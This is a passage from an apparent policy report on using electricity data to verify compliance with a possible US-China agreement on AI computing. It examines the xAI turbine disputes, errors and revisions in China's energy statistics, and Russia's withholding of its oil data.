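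The US government does not have a full count of its own, and it publishes no regular equivalent of China's monthly figure for internet data services. In March 2026 EIA began pilot surveys in Texas, Washington state and the area around Washington, DC, and identified 196 companies to approach (EIA, 2026). It had to limit its request to one site per company, and it told Senator Elizabeth Warren that responses had to be voluntary under the procedure it was using. The Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) reported that EIA planned a mandatory survey once the pilots ended, by 30 September at the latest.

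EIA had reason to be cautious. Kearney reports that in 2024 it used emergency powers to demand data from cryptocurrency mines and stopped after two mining companies sued. China's government, by contrast, sent inspectors to look for mines in 2021.

### Counting turbines in Memphis

Electricity that a site generates itself is the largest gap in the public data, and a dispute in Memphis, Tennessee, shows how outsiders can partly fill it. In June 2024 the city's chamber of commerce announced that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, would build a supercomputer there, later known as Colossus 1. Residents soon noticed gas turbines on the site.

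The Southern Environmental Law Center (SELC), whose lawyers have since taken xAI to court, gives a timeline in *Inside Memphis’ fight against xAI*. In August 2024, SELC asked the county health department for any permits covering the site, and the department had none. xAI applied for a permit for 15 turbines in January 2025.

In April 2025 SELC had the site photographed from the air and counted 35 turbines. Days later the mayor, Paul Young, said that only 15 were running. The photographs could not show whether he was right, because an idle turbine looks much like a working one. SELC arranged another flight with a thermal camera and found more than 30 running. Anyone who had relied on the permit application or the mayor would have missed over half the running turbines.

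The same thing happened on a larger scale across the state line. An xAI affiliate bought a former power station in Southaven, Mississippi, to supply a second data center, Colossus 2. Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the House energy committee, used court documents to trace the build-up of turbines there in a letter to Musk. Pallone (2026) writes that a consultant told the state's environmental regulator in August 2025 that 13 turbines were about to start and that the company planned 16. By the end of that month, 18 were already on site. SELC says the public found out in November, when neighbours complained about the noise.

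The turbine count kept rising, and the sources do not quite agree on it. xAI acknowledged 27 turbines in January 2026. *Musk's xAI Adds 19 New Gas Turbines Despite Ongoing Lawsuit* (Taft, 2026) reports a total of 46 in early May, based on emails that SELC obtained through a public records request. A court filing that Pallone cites gives 57 for about the same date and at least 60 by June. *xAI is running 59 unpermitted gas turbines, twice what it has admitted* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Reuters count of 59 in July. Some of these figures may cover only turbines in use, and others every turbine on the property.

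The difference in power is larger than the turbine counts suggest, because the turbines vary in size. According to the lawsuit against xAI, the first 27 can generate at least 495 MW. By the company's figures, the 60 can generate at least 1,445 MW. The extra 950 MW could power about 730,000 H100s, but capacity is only an upper limit, and xAI presumably keeps some turbines in reserve. A thermal image has a similar weakness, because it shows that a turbine is hot at one moment but not how many megawatt-hours it produces in a month.

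The Mississippi regulator had the consultant's figures months before the neighbours complained. The Vanguard USA's *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive* reports that the regulator had accepted in July 2025 that turbines on trailers would count as "mobile" and "temporary". Floodlight's *A different set of rules* describes how journalists later used a thermal drone to record the plant at work. The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, sued in April 2026. On 30 October a federal judge ruled that the turbines were not mobile sources and let the case go ahead, but had not yet decided whether to order them shut down. Pallone writes that the legal fights have provided some of the only transparency about the company's operations.

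### Does competition deserve the credit?

The Memphis case counts against the idea that markets produce openness, because Memphis has no competitive electricity market. The city owns the local utility, which buys its power from the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal corporation. SELC succeeded because it could demand government emails, charter a plane and go to court. A foreign verifier could do none of this in a host state that controls its airspace and its judges, and would have to rely mostly on satellites.

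As in the Texas example, competition still helps by giving several organisations a financial interest in correct meter readings, but it does little to stop a government determined to keep a secret. During the Second World War, private companies ran the uranium plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, under government contract. The plants used hundreds of megawatts, yet most of their workers did not know what they were making. A modern US government could put a data center on a military base, give security clearances to the few utility staff who needed to know, and prosecute anyone who talked.

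The US government has already cited national security as a reason to keep an AI site powered. In June 2026 the Justice Department intervened on xAI's side in the NAACP's lawsuit, arguing that the US military relied on xAI's model, Grok. *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines* (Stan, 2026) reports that the court rejected the department's motion to dismiss the case in October, and xAI's later that month. A Chinese court would be very unlikely to overrule the Chinese government in this way. But the plant in dispute was already publicly known, and the US government had not tried to classify it.

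Private ownership also lets companies withhold information from their own government, a problem China has to a lesser degree. In August 2026 the governor of Texas ordered an audit of every data center waiting for a grid connection, partly to find out who owned them. Patel's *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue* (2026) reports that projects that refuse to answer could lose access to the grid. ERCOT planned to check information from 250 to 300 large users by December, and to question those asking for 25 to 75 MW as well. Houston Public Media's *ERCOT says it plans to complete governor's data center audit by December* (2026) notes that the pause on new approvals does not apply to data centers that generate their own power and need no connection. The threat of losing grid access therefore gives those data centers little reason to answer.

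If the United States signed an agreement to limit AI computing, a company could break it using power from its own turbines without federal officials knowing, much as a Chinese province could without Beijing knowing. The press would be more likely to report the American violation, but the federal government might need new legislation before it could demand the records that would show whether it had happened.

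### State ownership under different rules

France shows that a state can own most of its power system and still publish a lot of data about it. The government owns all of EDF, which runs the country's nuclear reactors and owns just over half of the transmission operator, RTE. EU rules require RTE to act independently of EDF and to publish the output of each reactor. Traders across Europe trade on those figures, so a false one could cost them money. Neighbouring countries also meter the lines that cross the French border.

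A competitive electricity market helps a verifier check supply more than demand. Tanner and colleagues mention a 12-year contract under which EDF provides the data-center company Data4 with 40 MW from its reactors. Those terms are public, but Data4's actual load is not, and the people who can read the meter probably work for EDF or one of its subsidiaries. The French government would find it easier to hide a 130 MW customer than Texas would, though it would still have to reconcile the published output of its reactors with the published load.

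The Gulf monarchies are closer to the Chinese model. In Abu Dhabi, which is planning an AI campus of up to 5 GW with American companies, one state company buys the output of the large power plants and another government-controlled company owns the networks. There is no equivalent of the ENTSO-E platform and little chance of a local group suing for the records. A foreign verifier has other possible sources, because international energy companies hold shares in many of the plants and the banks that finance the plants normally receive figures on their output. The chips are American and need export licences, so the US government could make reports from the campus a condition of supplying them. It would have less leverage if the campus could buy good chips elsewhere.

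### Equal access or equal confidence?

If the United States and China made an agreement, China would start with much more information. Even before any inspections, Chinese analysts could download the monthly output of almost every sizeable American power plant, read the air permits and follow the lawsuits. American analysts would have little more than totals for China, plus whatever they could learn from satellites or spies.

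The simplest rule would be equal access, in which each side hands over the same records, such as the load of every customer above 10 MW. Both governments could defend it at home because neither would give more than it received. But the records would be more useful to Beijing than to Washington. If the American records left out a large data center, Chinese analysts might notice a permit for its generators or a complaint from its neighbours. American analysts would have far less information to check the Chinese records against.

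Giving both sides about equal confidence would require China to accept more meters, visits or raw data than the United States. That is hard to negotiate, as it was during the Cold War. In 1955, President Eisenhower proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union let each other photograph their territory from the air, but Soviet leaders dismissed the idea as spying. Detailed maps of the United States were already on sale, so the Soviets had less to gain from the flights and more secrecy to lose.

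Chinese negotiators could add that American openness is not a treaty commitment. Congress could restrict EIA's data next year, and a president could exempt a site on security grounds. The 1998 law that applies the Chemical Weapons Convention in the United States is a precedent. It requires inspectors to get a warrant if a plant's owner refuses entry, and it lets the president refuse an inspection that might threaten national security. Beijing could also point to Southaven, where the owner of a gas plant of more than 1,400 MW told the public much less than it told the regulator. Beijing would have good reason to ask for inspections in America too, especially at sites that generate their own power.

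American negotiators would reply that a country should not face lighter verification because it is secretive. If both sides provide identical files but only one file can be checked, the closed country has more room to cheat, and its rival will suspect it of cheating. That suspicion could end the agreement even if China were complying. An agreement that is supposed to last should aim to give both sides equal confidence rather than require identical files.

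A treaty could seek better evidence without naming either country as the one that must open up. The United States and China would both promise to keep publishing a basic set of records, and would have the same right to demand a meter reading or a visit whenever those records weren't enough to resolve a question about a site. The United States would probably use that right more often, because China's public records are less informative, but China could reduce the number of requests by publishing more.

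## How far can China's official energy statistics be trusted?

An American analyst checking China's compliance from public data would have to start with national and provincial totals. Researchers have found large errors in China's energy totals since the late 1990s, mostly in the coal figures. These errors matter for electricity too, because coal produces more than half of China's power and a verifier might want to check reported electricity output against the fuel power stations burned.

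### The missing coal of the late 1990s

Between 1996 and 1999, China's reported output of primary energy (coal, oil, gas and power from sources such as hydroelectric dams) fell by 18 per cent, while the government reported strong economic growth. In *Accuracy and Reliability of China's Energy Statistics* (2001), Jonathan Sinton, an energy analyst at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, compared the government's own tables with one another to try to find out how both could be true.

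In China's official statistics, coal use in 1999 and 2000 exceeded production by 370 million tonnes, or about 15 per cent of all the coal used in those two years. Imports could not explain the difference, because China was a net exporter of coal. Stockpiles might have supplied about 100 million tonnes, but that was only enough to cover the exports, so the full 370 million tonnes had no recorded source.

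Sinton suspected that small mines explained the gap. The government began a campaign to close them in 1998 and claimed that by the end of 2000 it had shut 46,000 of the 74,000 coal mines open in 1997. Journalists, including some at a state-run coal newspaper, found that many had reopened. The National Bureau of Statistics either had no figures for officially closed mines or could not publish them. Sinton calculated that if half the closed mines had reopened and each produced 8,000 tonnes a year, together they would produce 183 million tonnes, almost exactly the annual gap. He called this calculation hypothetical because nobody had counted the reopened mines.

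Chinese researchers made estimates of their own. China Brief's *China's Botched Coal Statistics*, an article from 2006, brings several of them together.

| Year | Unreported coal production, by Liu Xueyi and Liu Anhua (million tonnes) | Other estimates (million tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| 1998 | 52 | 155 of unreported consumption (Energy Research Institute) |
| 1999 | 225 | 370 for 1999 and 2000 together (Sinton) |
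| 2000 | 260 | More than 100 from small rural mines alone (Pan Weier) |
| 2001 | 175 | 209 (Pan Weier) |
| 2002 | 173 | None given |

The estimates differ widely for some years, partly because they do not all measure the same thing, but all indicate that a great deal of coal was missing from the records. According to China Brief, local governments in coal regions wanted the tax revenue from mines that Beijing had told them to close, so they let the mines run and understated how much coal their areas produced and used.

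The statistics bureau was in a poor position to catch them. Sinton found that fewer than half a dozen people there compiled the national energy statistics. The US Energy Information Administration had 375 staff, though they had other duties as well. The Chinese bureau also relied on branches that the provinces controlled. For 1993, several provinces reportedly did not submit an energy balance, the table in which supply must equal uses, losses and stock changes for each fuel and for electricity.

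The electricity figures looked much more normal, with reported consumption continuing to rise along with industrial output. Sinton had the impression that officials had good information on electricity use and poor information on coal use. He attributed the difference largely to state control, since the bureau could get figures from big state companies far more easily than from tens of thousands of private mines.

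State ownership made China's electricity statistics more accurate in the 1990s, when the state wanted accurate ones, so verifiers can't rely on that record if Beijing has something to hide.

### The 2015 revision

The bureau has since corrected its energy figures repeatedly. *The consistency of China's energy statistics and its implications for climate policy* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2018) counts three major revisions after 2005. China Brief describes an early correction, released with little publicity in February 2006, that raised the figure for 2001 energy consumption by about 6 per cent.

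The revision that attracted most attention abroad came in 2015. EIA's *Recent statistical revisions suggest higher historical coal consumption in China* (2015) reported that the bureau had raised its figures for coal consumption from 2000 to 2013 by up to 14 per cent, measured by energy content, and for coal production by up to 7 per cent. *The Revision of China's Energy and Coal Consumption Data* (Mathews and Tan, 2015) reported that the consumption figure for 2012 rose from 3.5 billion tonnes to 4.1 billion.

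The volume that introduced the new numbers contained no explanation for them. EIA thought the likely cause was familiar weaknesses in the statistics, and it did not accuse anyone of hiding coal. It pointed to provincial reports that did not add up to the national totals, inconsistent reporting methods, and a coal market too big and fast-changing for statisticians to follow accurately.

After the New York Times reported the revision on its front page that November, other commentators took it as proof that China had been concealing how much coal it burned. Mathews and Tan disagreed. They pointed out that, according to the statistics bureau, the new data came from the 2013 national economic census, which had recorded small and medium-sized firms better than before. More than half of the energy use that the revision added for 2012 was in three industries (chemicals, iron and steel, and mineral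 products such as cement). They also thought that many small steel mills and coal mines had opened without official approval, and owners of unapproved businesses have little reason to report their energy use honestly.

Their best argument is that the bureau also raised its figures for energy from non-fossil sources, by 15 to 22 per cent. A government that wanted to look cleaner than it was would have had little reason to understate its hydroelectric and wind power. But the figures are in tonnes of coal equivalent, so part of the increase may come from a different conversion factor rather than newly counted electricity.

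Even without that doubt, the argument only counts against a plan in Beijing to make China look green. Factory owners and local officials may still have hidden coal for reasons of their own, which would fit well with what happened in the 1990s. Mathews and Tan also take the publication of unwelcome figures as a sign of growing openness, which seems fair but does not show what officials knew in 2012. The evidence as a whole suggests poor data collection, made worse by deliberate underreporting below the national level.

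Li and colleagues similarly trace most of the changes to "scattered coal", which households and small businesses burn in stoves and boilers, and find the oil and gas data generally reliable. But Mathews and Tan attribute 11 per cent of the extra coal in 2012 to electricity generation, so anyone who had checked that year's electricity output against the official fuel figures would have used figures that were too low.

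### Half the farm electricity disappears

In 2018, China's National Energy Administration, which publishes the monthly electricity consumption figures, announced that farming and related activities had used 6.5 billion kWh (6.5 TWh) in June, 6.6 per cent more than a year earlier. But the agency had previously given 12 billion kWh for June 2017, as Wang (2018) pointed out in *China's official figures*. Comparing the two published figures gives a fall of about 46 per cent.

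The most likely explanation is a change of categories. China's electricity statisticians adopted a new industry classification that year, which counts support services for farming, such as irrigation, as services rather than agriculture. Officials probably recalculated the 2017 figure under the new classification, to about 6.1 billion kWh, and used that to work out the growth rate. Reported farm use also stayed at the lower level. China Energy Portal's *2019 Q2 electricity and energy statistics* gives 34.5 TWh for the first half of 2019, or less than 6 TWh a month.

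If so, nearly 6 TWh had moved to another line of the table, and the total for the month, which China Daily (2018) put at more than 566 TWh, did not have to change. The move was presumably innocent, but it had the same effect on the accounts as deliberate relabelling. The amount moved was about five times what the 130 MW site would use in a year, and economists noticed only because they still had the old figure for farming.

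Sector labels were misleading in the 1990s too. Sinton found that China's statistics counted much of the fuel burned by trucks and cars under industry, farming or households, depending on who owned the vehicle. Today, the electricity used by a bank's or steel company's data center could likewise be counted under finance or steel, even if every entry is honest.

### Two totals for the same electricity

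A verifier could also mistake a difference in coverage for fraud. The National Bureau of Statistics' *Energy Production in December 2025* (2026) covers only industrial enterprises "above the designated size", which normally means annual revenue of at least 20 million yuan. The China Electricity Council, the power companies' association, uses a plant-size threshold instead, usually leaving plants below 6 MW out of its monthly figures but including them in its annual total.

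Rooftop solar is the main reason this matters. The bureau's monthly generation figure leaves out the output of households and small workshops because they are not large industrial enterprises, but the Energy Administration still counts that electricity as consumption. China's definition of consumption includes line losses and power stations' own use, and the country trades little electricity with its neighbours, so total consumption is a good stand-in for the council's full generation total.

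The generation figures in the table come from China Information News for 2025 and from etnet's *【聚焦數據】內地10月原煤產量降幅收窄，原油產量增速加快* (2026) for 2026.

| Period | Generation by larger firms | Reported growth | Total consumption | Reported growth | Difference, as share of consumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 9,716 TWh | 2.2% | 10,368 TWh | 5.0% | 6.3% |
| January to October 2026 | 8,290 TWh | 1.8% | 8,944 TWh | 3.7% | 7.3% |
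| October 2026 | 794 TWh | −2.1% | 871 TWh | 1.6% | 8.8% |

According to China Energy Portal, electricity generation was only 0.9 per cent below consumption in the first half of 2019. The gap has widened since then, probably mostly because small solar installations have multiplied, although the 2019 generation figures may not cover exactly the same producers as the later ones.

In October 2026 the two series moved in opposite directions. Ordinary differences in coverage are enough to explain this, but someone who expected cheating could easily mistake it for evidence. The gap between the totals averaged about 90 GW over the first ten months of the year, so a secret site would be hard to spot in it.

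The list of firms above the threshold changes every year, but the bureau calculates growth by comparing the same set of firms in both years. Dividing this year's published total by last year's will therefore often give a different growth rate from the official one, even if no one has altered the data.

### Electricity as a test of GDP

Many economists have trusted China's electricity figures more than its gross domestic product (GDP) figures. Li Keqiang, who later became premier, shared this view. In 2007, when he was Party secretary of Liaoning province, he told the American ambassador that GDP figures were "man-made" and that he preferred to look at electricity use, rail freight and bank lending, according to a diplomatic cable published by WikiLeaks. In 2010 The Economist combined the three measures into what it called the Li Keqiang index.

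The index uses electricity because it was harder to misreport than GDP. Statisticians build GDP from thousands of returns and many estimates, and local officials used to win promotion by reporting fast growth. Electricity is metered and customers pay for it, and for a long time few careers depended on the total. If factories reported 10 per cent more output but used no more power, the production figures were probably wrong.

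The same reasoning led some people to doubt China's GDP figures for the late 1990s, which showed growth while reported energy use fell. Sinton cites the economist Thomas Rawski, who argued that real growth in 1998 and 1999 was 2 per cent or less. But much of the apparent fall in energy use came from unreported coal, so the energy figures were a poor check on GDP. Electricity figures would have shown a smaller discrepancy, because they kept rising.

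Even with accurate meters, electricity is only a rough measure of growth. Services made up 57.7 per cent of China's GDP in 2025, according to the statistics bureau's annual communiqué, but they used only about 20 per cent of the country's electricity in the first ten months of 2026. An economy that moves from steel to software can grow quickly while using little extra power. For 2015, officials initially reported growth of 0.5 per cent in electricity use and 6.9 per cent in GDP. Some analysts saw this as evidence that the GDP figure was exaggerated, but a slump in heavy industry would explain at least part of the gap.

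Switching from other fuels to electricity has the opposite effect on the comparison. When a driver replaces a petrol car with an electric one, electricity use rises without a matching rise in output. From January to October 2026, charging and battery-swapping services used 150 TWh, 55.9 per cent more than a year earlier, according to etnet. On those figures, this increase accounts for about a sixth of the growth in China's electricity consumption.

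Weather also affects the figures. Household electricity consumption fell by 6.4 per cent in October 2026. Officials attributed the fall to unusual heat in eastern and central China in October 2025, which had kept air conditioners running, according to United Daily News, a Taiwanese newspaper. Total consumption grew by 1.6 per cent in October 2026, but by about 2.8 per cent if households are excluded.

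Checking China's GDP figures against electricity data can give different results depending on the series used. China reported GDP growth of 5.0 per cent for 2025. The 5.0 per cent growth in electricity consumption seems to confirm that figure, and the 2.2 per cent growth in generation by the larger firms seems to cast doubt on it, but neither comparison is strong evidence.

A group of economists that included staff of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York refined the method by using satellite images of night-time light to work out how much weight each of Li's three indicators should have. They concluded that growth had probably been no lower than the official rate. This is some reassurance about GDP figures over long periods, but it does not verify any single entry in the electricity accounts.

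The GDP test also worked best while nobody was trying to defeat it. Xinhua's *China's power use up 5.8 pct in June* (2024) calls electricity consumption "a key barometer of economic activity", so officials now know people use it this way. Economists have often used electricity data to expose exaggerated growth, but they have very little experience with a government that falsifies the electricity data itself.

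### Weak coverage, local incentives and central deception

An official number can be wrong because statisticians never reached the people who had the information, because local officials had a reason to change it, or because the central government decided to mislead outsiders. A verifier would have to respond to each problem differently. In China, there is much more evidence of poor coverage and local interference than of deception by the central government.

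Official statistics can be wrong without anyone lying, because the bureau misses some producers and users, mainly small private ones that are hard to find. These omissions account for much of the problem with the coal data, and a census usually reveals them. Published figures for a large data center on the public grid should be much less affected than those for a village coal mine, because the data center cannot draw power without a contract and a meter.

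The effect of local incentives is harder to see in electricity data, but air pollution data offer a good natural experiment. Beijing judges city leaders partly on air quality, and those leaders' own staff used to run the monitoring stations. The central government then replaced manual reporting with automatic monitors, city by city. *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2022) compares the pollution that stations reported just before and just after the switch. Because cities switched on different days, changes in weather or factory output should not have produced a jump on exactly those days.

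Greenstone and colleagues found that reported concentrations of PM10, a standard measure of fine dust, rose immediately by 35 per cent and stayed higher. If falsification caused the whole jump, cities had been leaving out about a quarter of their pollution. Some of the increase may instead come from better instruments, since the researchers describe the earlier information as biased and imperfect. Residents evidently believed the new readings, because online searches for face masks and air filters also increased.

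Comparisons of air pollution readings also suggest deliberate underreporting. In four out of five Chinese cities where American diplomatic posts had monitors, local stations tended to report less pollution than the American ones on bad days.

Automating pollution monitoring did not end local influence over it. In 2016 Beijing put outside firms in charge of running the monitoring stations. Fisman, Wang and Ye (2026) found in *Strategic Capture of Monitors* that city governments then awarded more contracts to the firms monitoring them, and that reported pollution fell afterwards.

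A power meter is harder to falsify quietly than an air monitor because a grid company loses revenue if it understates a customer's use, while a city loses nothing by understating its smog. But local officials in China also have targets for energy use, and those in a province about to miss its target have a reason to leave some electricity use out of the statistics or count it in a more favorable category. The air-quality studies suggest that some officials would do this if they could.

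The new automated air-quality monitors improved the data because Beijing wanted to know how dirty the air was and took control of the readings away from local officials. If Beijing itself were hiding something, a network that sends every reading to Beijing would give a foreign verifier no protection.

None of the episodes in the coal and electricity data shows that the central government falsified energy figures to deceive other countries. The closest case is a 2026 dispute about carbon emissions. China reports its progress on climate change through carbon intensity, the amount of carbon dioxide it emits per unit of GDP, but has never publicly defined how it calculates this. Myllyvirta's *China's new carbon metric leaves Germany-sized gap in its emissions* calculates total emissions from the official intensity figures. The earlier annual figures implied that emissions rose 14 per cent between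 2020 and 2025, while the newest ones imply a rise of 7 per cent. The difference is 730 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year.

*Noii indicatori privind emisiile de carbon din China au „șters” jumătate*, the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3's version of a Reuters report, gives the researchers' explanation that the new method appears to leave out coal and oil that factories turn into chemicals, a growing use. They say it also appears to include emissions from industrial processes such as making cement, which have been falling. Both changes make the trend look better. The planning and environment ministries did not immediately reply to Reuters' questions.

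This looks like a change of definition that the government chose not to announce, and it makes China's climate targets easier to meet. It still differs from entering a false number. China is free to define its own climate targets under the UN agreements, and outsiders could use other data on fuel use to work out what had probably changed. An AI agreement should therefore specify how each side measures electricity use and require both to recalculate earlier years whenever the method changes.

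### What recent reforms can fix

China has repeatedly tried to improve its statistics, and the reforms show which problems its leaders worry about. In 2006 the government put the National Bureau of Statistics' survey teams under direct central supervision to reduce the influence of local officials. Large firms began submitting their data directly online in 2012, and China amended its Statistics Law in 2024.

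In the latest change, in November 2026, the statistics bureau replaced its energy department with one that covers both energy and the environment, including carbon emissions, and set up another to run national censuses, according to World Journal, a Chinese-language newspaper. Statistical offices at every level must also take more responsibility for checking the data they pass on. The census department may be the more useful reform for energy data, because the 2013 census led to the largest known correction of the coal figures.

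These measures address poor coverage and local interference, but they might make it easier for the central government to maintain a false figure. When a power company files directly with Beijing, fewer local officials handle the report, so fewer people outside the capital would notice if someone in Beijing changed it.

### What a verifier can take from the record

Past checks give a verifier decent grounds for trusting China's national electricity total in ordinary times. Sinton found that it moved with industrial output as expected, and in the modelling that China Brief describes, the electricity data for 2000 were acceptable although the coal data were not. Neither check used independent meters, so they could reveal a large error but not a small, careful falsification. Figures for individual sectors deserve less confidence because officials can change what a sector label covers without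 changing the total.

Even very large errors in the coal data took years to correct. Coal that small mines sold in 1999 was missing from the official figures well into the following decade, and the bureau did not add 600 million tonnes to its 2012 figure until 2015. That much coal could generate more than 1,000 TWh. A secret training run might last three months and use a tiny fraction of that electricity, so a correction three years later would come too late to stop it.

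Some falsehoods in Chinese statistics may never be discovered, because researchers know only about the errors that left a contradiction in the published tables or that Beijing later corrected. In most of these cases, the central government had good reason to want accurate figures. For example, China Brief describes how China's environmental agency relied on coal figures to estimate sulphur pollution, and struggled to keep its acid-rain targets credible when those figures dropped unexpectedly after 1996.

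The central government would have no such need with a secret data center, because it would already know how much power the site was using. If officials had relabelled the site, a later census would correct the entry only if Beijing wanted it to. China's past statistical errors are therefore very weak evidence about the chance of finding such a site, however one judges the bureau's record.

The published data still have some use. A verifier should keep a copy of every release, since the 2018 farm figures made sense only when compared with the previous year's. It should also learn how the series normally behave, including their odd revisions and gaps in coverage, before relying on them in a dispute. Otherwise it could accuse China of hiding a data center when officials had only moved irrigation pumps to another category.

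## What can be learned when a government stops publishing energy data?

Researchers found the errors in China's coal and farm figures by comparing one release with another, which works only while the government keeps publishing. Russia has withheld much of its oil data since 2022, and efforts to replace those data give a fair idea of what outsiders can reconstruct.

### How Russia closed its oil statistics

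Before the invasion of Ukraine, oil traders got detailed Russian data from CDU TEK, an Energy Ministry unit that sent monthly reports to its clients. On 2 April 2022 the reports didn't arrive. According to JPT's *Russia Says It Is Limiting Oil Data Access To Protect Local Market*, the ministry explained on 14 April that others could use the information to put pressure on the Russian market. At first, the ministry withheld data on crude output by company and deliveries to buyers at home and abroad.

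On 24 June CDU TEK stopped publishing a second batch of reports, listed in Interfax's *CDU TEK stops disclosing data on gas, coal, oil refining, drilling* (2022). The worst loss for tracking electricity was the regional data on gas use by each branch of industry. Gas plants produce nearly half of Russia's power, so those data might have helped outsiders check how much electricity a region was generating.

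Rosstat, Russia's statistics office, was still publishing monthly oil output. A law passed in February 2023 let the government temporarily suspend publication of any economic indicator, according to OSW (2023), a research institute in Warsaw. On 26 April, Prime Minister Mikhail Mishustin suspended oil and gas output figures until April 2024. Meduza's *Russia stops reporting official oil and gas extraction data* notes that Rosstat's industrial report that day already left them out.

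Rosstat next stopped publishing gasoline production figures at the end of May 2024, according to Interfax's *Russia stops publishing data on gasoline production* (2024). The last figures showed monthly output falling from 3.8 million tonnes in January to 3.4 million in April, while drone attacks were setting refineries on fire. In August, Rosstat also stopped publishing figures for diesel, fuel oil and the remaining oil products. According to Interfax's *Russia completely stops disclosing data on oil product production* (2024), it continued to publish only the percentage change for coke and oil products combined.

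The government has renewed its suspension of oil and gas output statistics every year. The 2025 renewal came late, and TASS reported it in *Cabinet extends suspension of oil, gas statistics publication until April 1, 2026* two weeks after the previous term had ended. Interfax's *Russian govt extends prohibition on disclosing oil and gas production statistics* (2026) reports a further extension to 1 April 2027.

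The order has never blocked all the data it covers. The prime minister and his deputies can make exceptions, and Rosstat has kept publishing gas output although the order covers gas. Coke production figures disappeared in August 2024 but were back in Rosstat's release on industrial production in 2025.

### The electricity figures that stayed public

Russia still publishes its main electricity statistics. Rosstat reports that the country generated 1,194 TWh in 2025 and breaks this down into nuclear, thermal and hydroelectric generation. Prime's *Выработка электроэнергии в России в январе-сентябре снизилась на 0,4%* (2026) reports 870 TWh for January to September 2026, with the same breakdown. The annual release excludes Donetsk, Luhansk, Zaporizhzhia and Kherson, the Ukrainian regions that Russia claimed to annex in 2022, so a data center in occupied territory would not appear in those totals.

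Russia's grid operator publishes regional data that is closer to what a verifier needs. In a February 2026 presentation, its head, Fedor Opadchiy, gave electricity use and record peaks for many regions, along with a tally of data centers, including cryptocurrency mines. These sites had permission to draw 4,325 MW in December 2025, up from 1,762 MW in July 2023, and about half of that 4,325 MW was in Siberia. He estimated their consumption at 29.5 TWh a year, or an average load of 3.4 GW. Russia provides this regional breakdown while at war and under sanctions, whereas China's monthly figure for internet data services has none.

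None of this identifies a single customer. The hourly planning figures that SO UPS (2025), the same grid operator, publishes are for whole regional grids, not individual plants. The annual totals are also too imprecise to reveal one site. AK&M (2026), a Russian news agency, compares Rosstat's total for 2025 with the grid operator's, which is 1,182 TWh including the isolated northern and eastern grids. The two differ by about 12 TWh, presumably because their coverage differs, and that gap is ten times what the 130 MW site would use in a year.

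### Official reasons and other explanations

Officials cited the risk of manipulation each time. The Energy Ministry's agency said sanctions had made industry data open to manipulation, which put CDU TEK's business partners at risk. The ministry later defended the halt in publishing gasoline figures as protection against market manipulation, and said published fuel data could set off "artificial frenzy" among buyers.

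Outsiders have suggested other motives. In *Secret Economy*, Starostina (2022) thought it more likely that the Kremlin feared revealing how badly the economy was doing or how much the war cost, and might also want to hide new routes for sanctioned imports. OSW emphasised propaganda, because a government can more easily claim that sanctions have failed if it chooses which numbers people see. A source at Rosstat told Starostina that officials conceal both weaknesses and strengths.

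Rosstat stopped publishing gasoline figures just as drones were damaging refineries, but the timing doesn't show why it stopped. Monthly figures would have helped Ukraine judge how much its attacks had achieved, but damaged refineries could also cause panic buying, as the ministry feared. The official explanation looks weaker for some later closures, because the data withheld had no obvious use to a speculator. The Moscow Times' *Russia Limits Access to Key Economic and Demographic Data Amid Downturn Concerns* reports that by 2024 Rosstat had withheld data on causes of death, which outsiders might have used to estimate military losses, and that it suspended monthly birth and death figures in 2025.

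On any of these accounts, Russia stopped publishing data that its opponents were using or that would have embarrassed it. National electricity totals were neither especially useful to an enemy nor especially embarrassing, so their continued publication is poor evidence of what Moscow would do if an AI agreement gave foreign governments a reason to study them.

### How outsiders rebuilt the oil figures

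Analysts began with the oil that leaves Russia. Importing countries publish customs records by country of origin. Tankers broadcast their position and draught (how deep the hull sits in the water), so trackers can estimate their cargo, and satellite images can sometimes show a ship that has switched off its transponder. Satellites also detect refinery fires and photograph storage tanks with floating roofs, where the shadows inside show roughly how full the tanks are. For oil that stays in Russia, analysts rely on company reports, refinery maintenance schedules and people in the trade.

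Each source has its own errors. Starostina points out that European importers might be buying Russian crude unknowingly, because sellers blend it with other oil and list the mixture under another name. Tanker counts at ports can err in the opposite direction. The pipeline from Kazakhstan to Novorossiysk, on Russia's Black Sea coast, can carry around 1.5 million barrels a day, but EIA (2025) puts the Russian share of its oil at only about 10 per cent. Counting every tanker there as Russian would overstate Russian exports by more than a million barrels a day.

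Outside estimates of national output nevertheless come fairly close to the official figure, which has occasionally become public. Siapress (2026), a news site in Russia's main oil region, reports that officials told an Energy Ministry meeting that output of oil and condensate had fallen by 0.9 per cent to 511.5 million tonnes, evidently in 2025. That implies 516 million tonnes in 2024, or some 10.3 million barrels a day at the usual 7.33 barrels per tonne. The EIA uses estimates for individual companies from Rystad Energy, a Norwegian consultancy, which add up to 10.7 million barrels a day for that year. The difference is about 3.5 per cent. A slightly higher conversion factor would remove it, and condensate, being lighter than crude, yields more barrels per tonne. However, the agreement may overstate how well outsiders can estimate output if their models draw on leaked or announced official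 figures.

The uncertainty is much larger for single facilities. EIA's sources put the capacity of the Taneco refinery, east of Moscow, between 170,000 and 320,000 barrels a day. Such errors can partly cancel out in a national total, but that would not help a verifier looking for one data center.

Short-term changes are also hard to verify. In early 2023 Russia announced an output cut of 500,000 barrels a day and later said it had made it. That April, Russian oil exports reached their highest level since the invasion of Ukraine, and the International Energy Agency concluded that Russia had not delivered the full cut. Exports alone could not prove either side right, because they could have risen despite the cut if refineries had used less oil or companies had sold oil from storage.

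Government revenue is an even rougher guide to output, because it also depends on prices, taxes and the exchange rate. Siapress suggests using it to follow the industry, and reports that oil and gas revenue in the first quarter of 2026 was 45.4 per cent lower than a year earlier, but output obviously hadn't fallen by nearly half.

Outsiders can sometimes calculate a missing number from the figures a government still publishes. Rosstat's release for 2025 gives the change in total mining output and separate changes for coal, metal ores, other minerals and mining services, leaving out only oil and gas extraction. Rosstat combines the branches using their shares of value added in 2018, so an analyst who has those shares can calculate the missing figure. The result would cover oil and gas together, but Rosstat publishes gas output separately. To hide one part of a total, a government must also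 withhold the total or at least one other part.

### Why the same methods fail for electricity

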